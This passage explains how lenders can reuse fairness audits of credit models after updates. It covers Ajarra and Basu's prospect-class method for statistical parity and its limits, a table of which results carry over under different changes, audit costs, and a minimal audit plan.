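A lender that updates its model every month will want to reuse some of its earlier results. Ajarra and Basu propose a method that makes this possible for statistical parity, the absolute gap in approval rates. Once the lender names a new class of models, such as random forests, the auditor uses a sample of the old model's decisions to search that class for models with the same gap, within a tolerance. Ajarra and Basu call these models the prospect class. If the lender picks one of them, the old result for statistical parity still holds.

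The auditor needs only decisions for this, not repayment data. The number of records needed depends on the "SP dimension", a measure of how many patterns of approval across the two groups the model class can produce. More flexible classes need more records, and halving the tolerance roughly quadruples the number. For a choice among 1,000 models, with a tolerance of five points and 95% confidence, the paper's formula gives about 86,000 records. Such formulas cover the worst case, so a real audit may need far fewer.

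Besides covering only approval rates, the result has other limits:

- It preserves the gap even if the gap is bad. In the running example, it would preserve a difference of 28 points.
- It ignores direction. A model that approved 40% of A and 68% of B would count as equivalent to the frozen model, which does the opposite.
- It assumes that the mix of applicants stays the same.
- The owner has to announce the new class truthfully, and some classes are too flexible to audit with any finite sample.

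The experiments are also small, with one dataset on reoffending and one on school students. The text reports that errors in the estimated gap stayed below a tolerance of 0.5 points, but the paper's table shows errors of 2.3 and 0.8 points with 1,000 records.

A lender that has the new model can usually skip this theory and score the old test records again. What it can reuse depends on the change:

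| Change | What carries over |
|---|---|
| Same model and software, same kind of applicants | The whole audit |
| Same model on new hardware or software | The whole audit, if a new run gives the same decisions and verdicts |
| Same model, but only the groups' base rates change | TPR and FPR results |
| Same scores with a new threshold | Results about the ranking of applicants, but not about decisions |
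| New model with the same approval rate in each group | DPR only |
| Any other retraining | Nothing until the lender scores the test records again |

The condition in the second row comes from Zhang and Chu, who would reopen an audit after any change to the hardware or its driver software.

Identical decisions on a test set don't prove that two models are identical, as Ceross and Zhu point out. If none of 1,000 decisions changes, the true share of changed decisions could still be as high as 0.3%. If none changes for a group with 40 people in the test set, the share for that group could be as high as about 7%. Evidence that a model hasn't changed should therefore come from the model files.

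### Cost and the smallest acceptable version

Computing is rarely the main cost. Zhang and Chu needed only minutes per setup to score tabular models. Their most expensive run, which used a language model with 24 billion parameters at full precision, would cost about 40 cents per 1,000 applicants at the hourly price they quote. Most of the expense comes from waiting for repayment outcomes, paying a panel to judge applications and having staff read files.

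A small team can leave out a good deal if it also gives up the claims that depend on it:

| Left out | Claim the team can no longer make |
|---|---|
| Control retrain | The feedback caused the improvement |
| Several training seeds | Retraining again would give a similar result |
| Panel's labels | Decisions now agree better with applicants' views |
| Individual metrics | The model treats similar people more alike |
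| Correction for multiple tests | No other metric got worse |

At a minimum, the team needs a copy of the frozen model, a test set that neither model has trained on, and a one-page plan with two primary metrics, a margin and a decision rule. It must score the same people with both models and count how many in each group gained or lost approval. The team can use a spreadsheet to calculate the group rates and the intervals for changes in TPR and FPR from those counts. It should then publish every planned result and name the person who made the decision.

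If the team can afford only one addition and wants to attribute a change to the feedback, it should run the control retrain. Five seeds per arm would be a reasonable start. With the 1.5-point standard deviation used earlier, the difference between the two arms' averages would have a standard error of about 0.95 points, compared with 2.1 for the difference between two single models. If the team only wants to know whether to deploy, it should spend the money on more test applicants from the smallest group.
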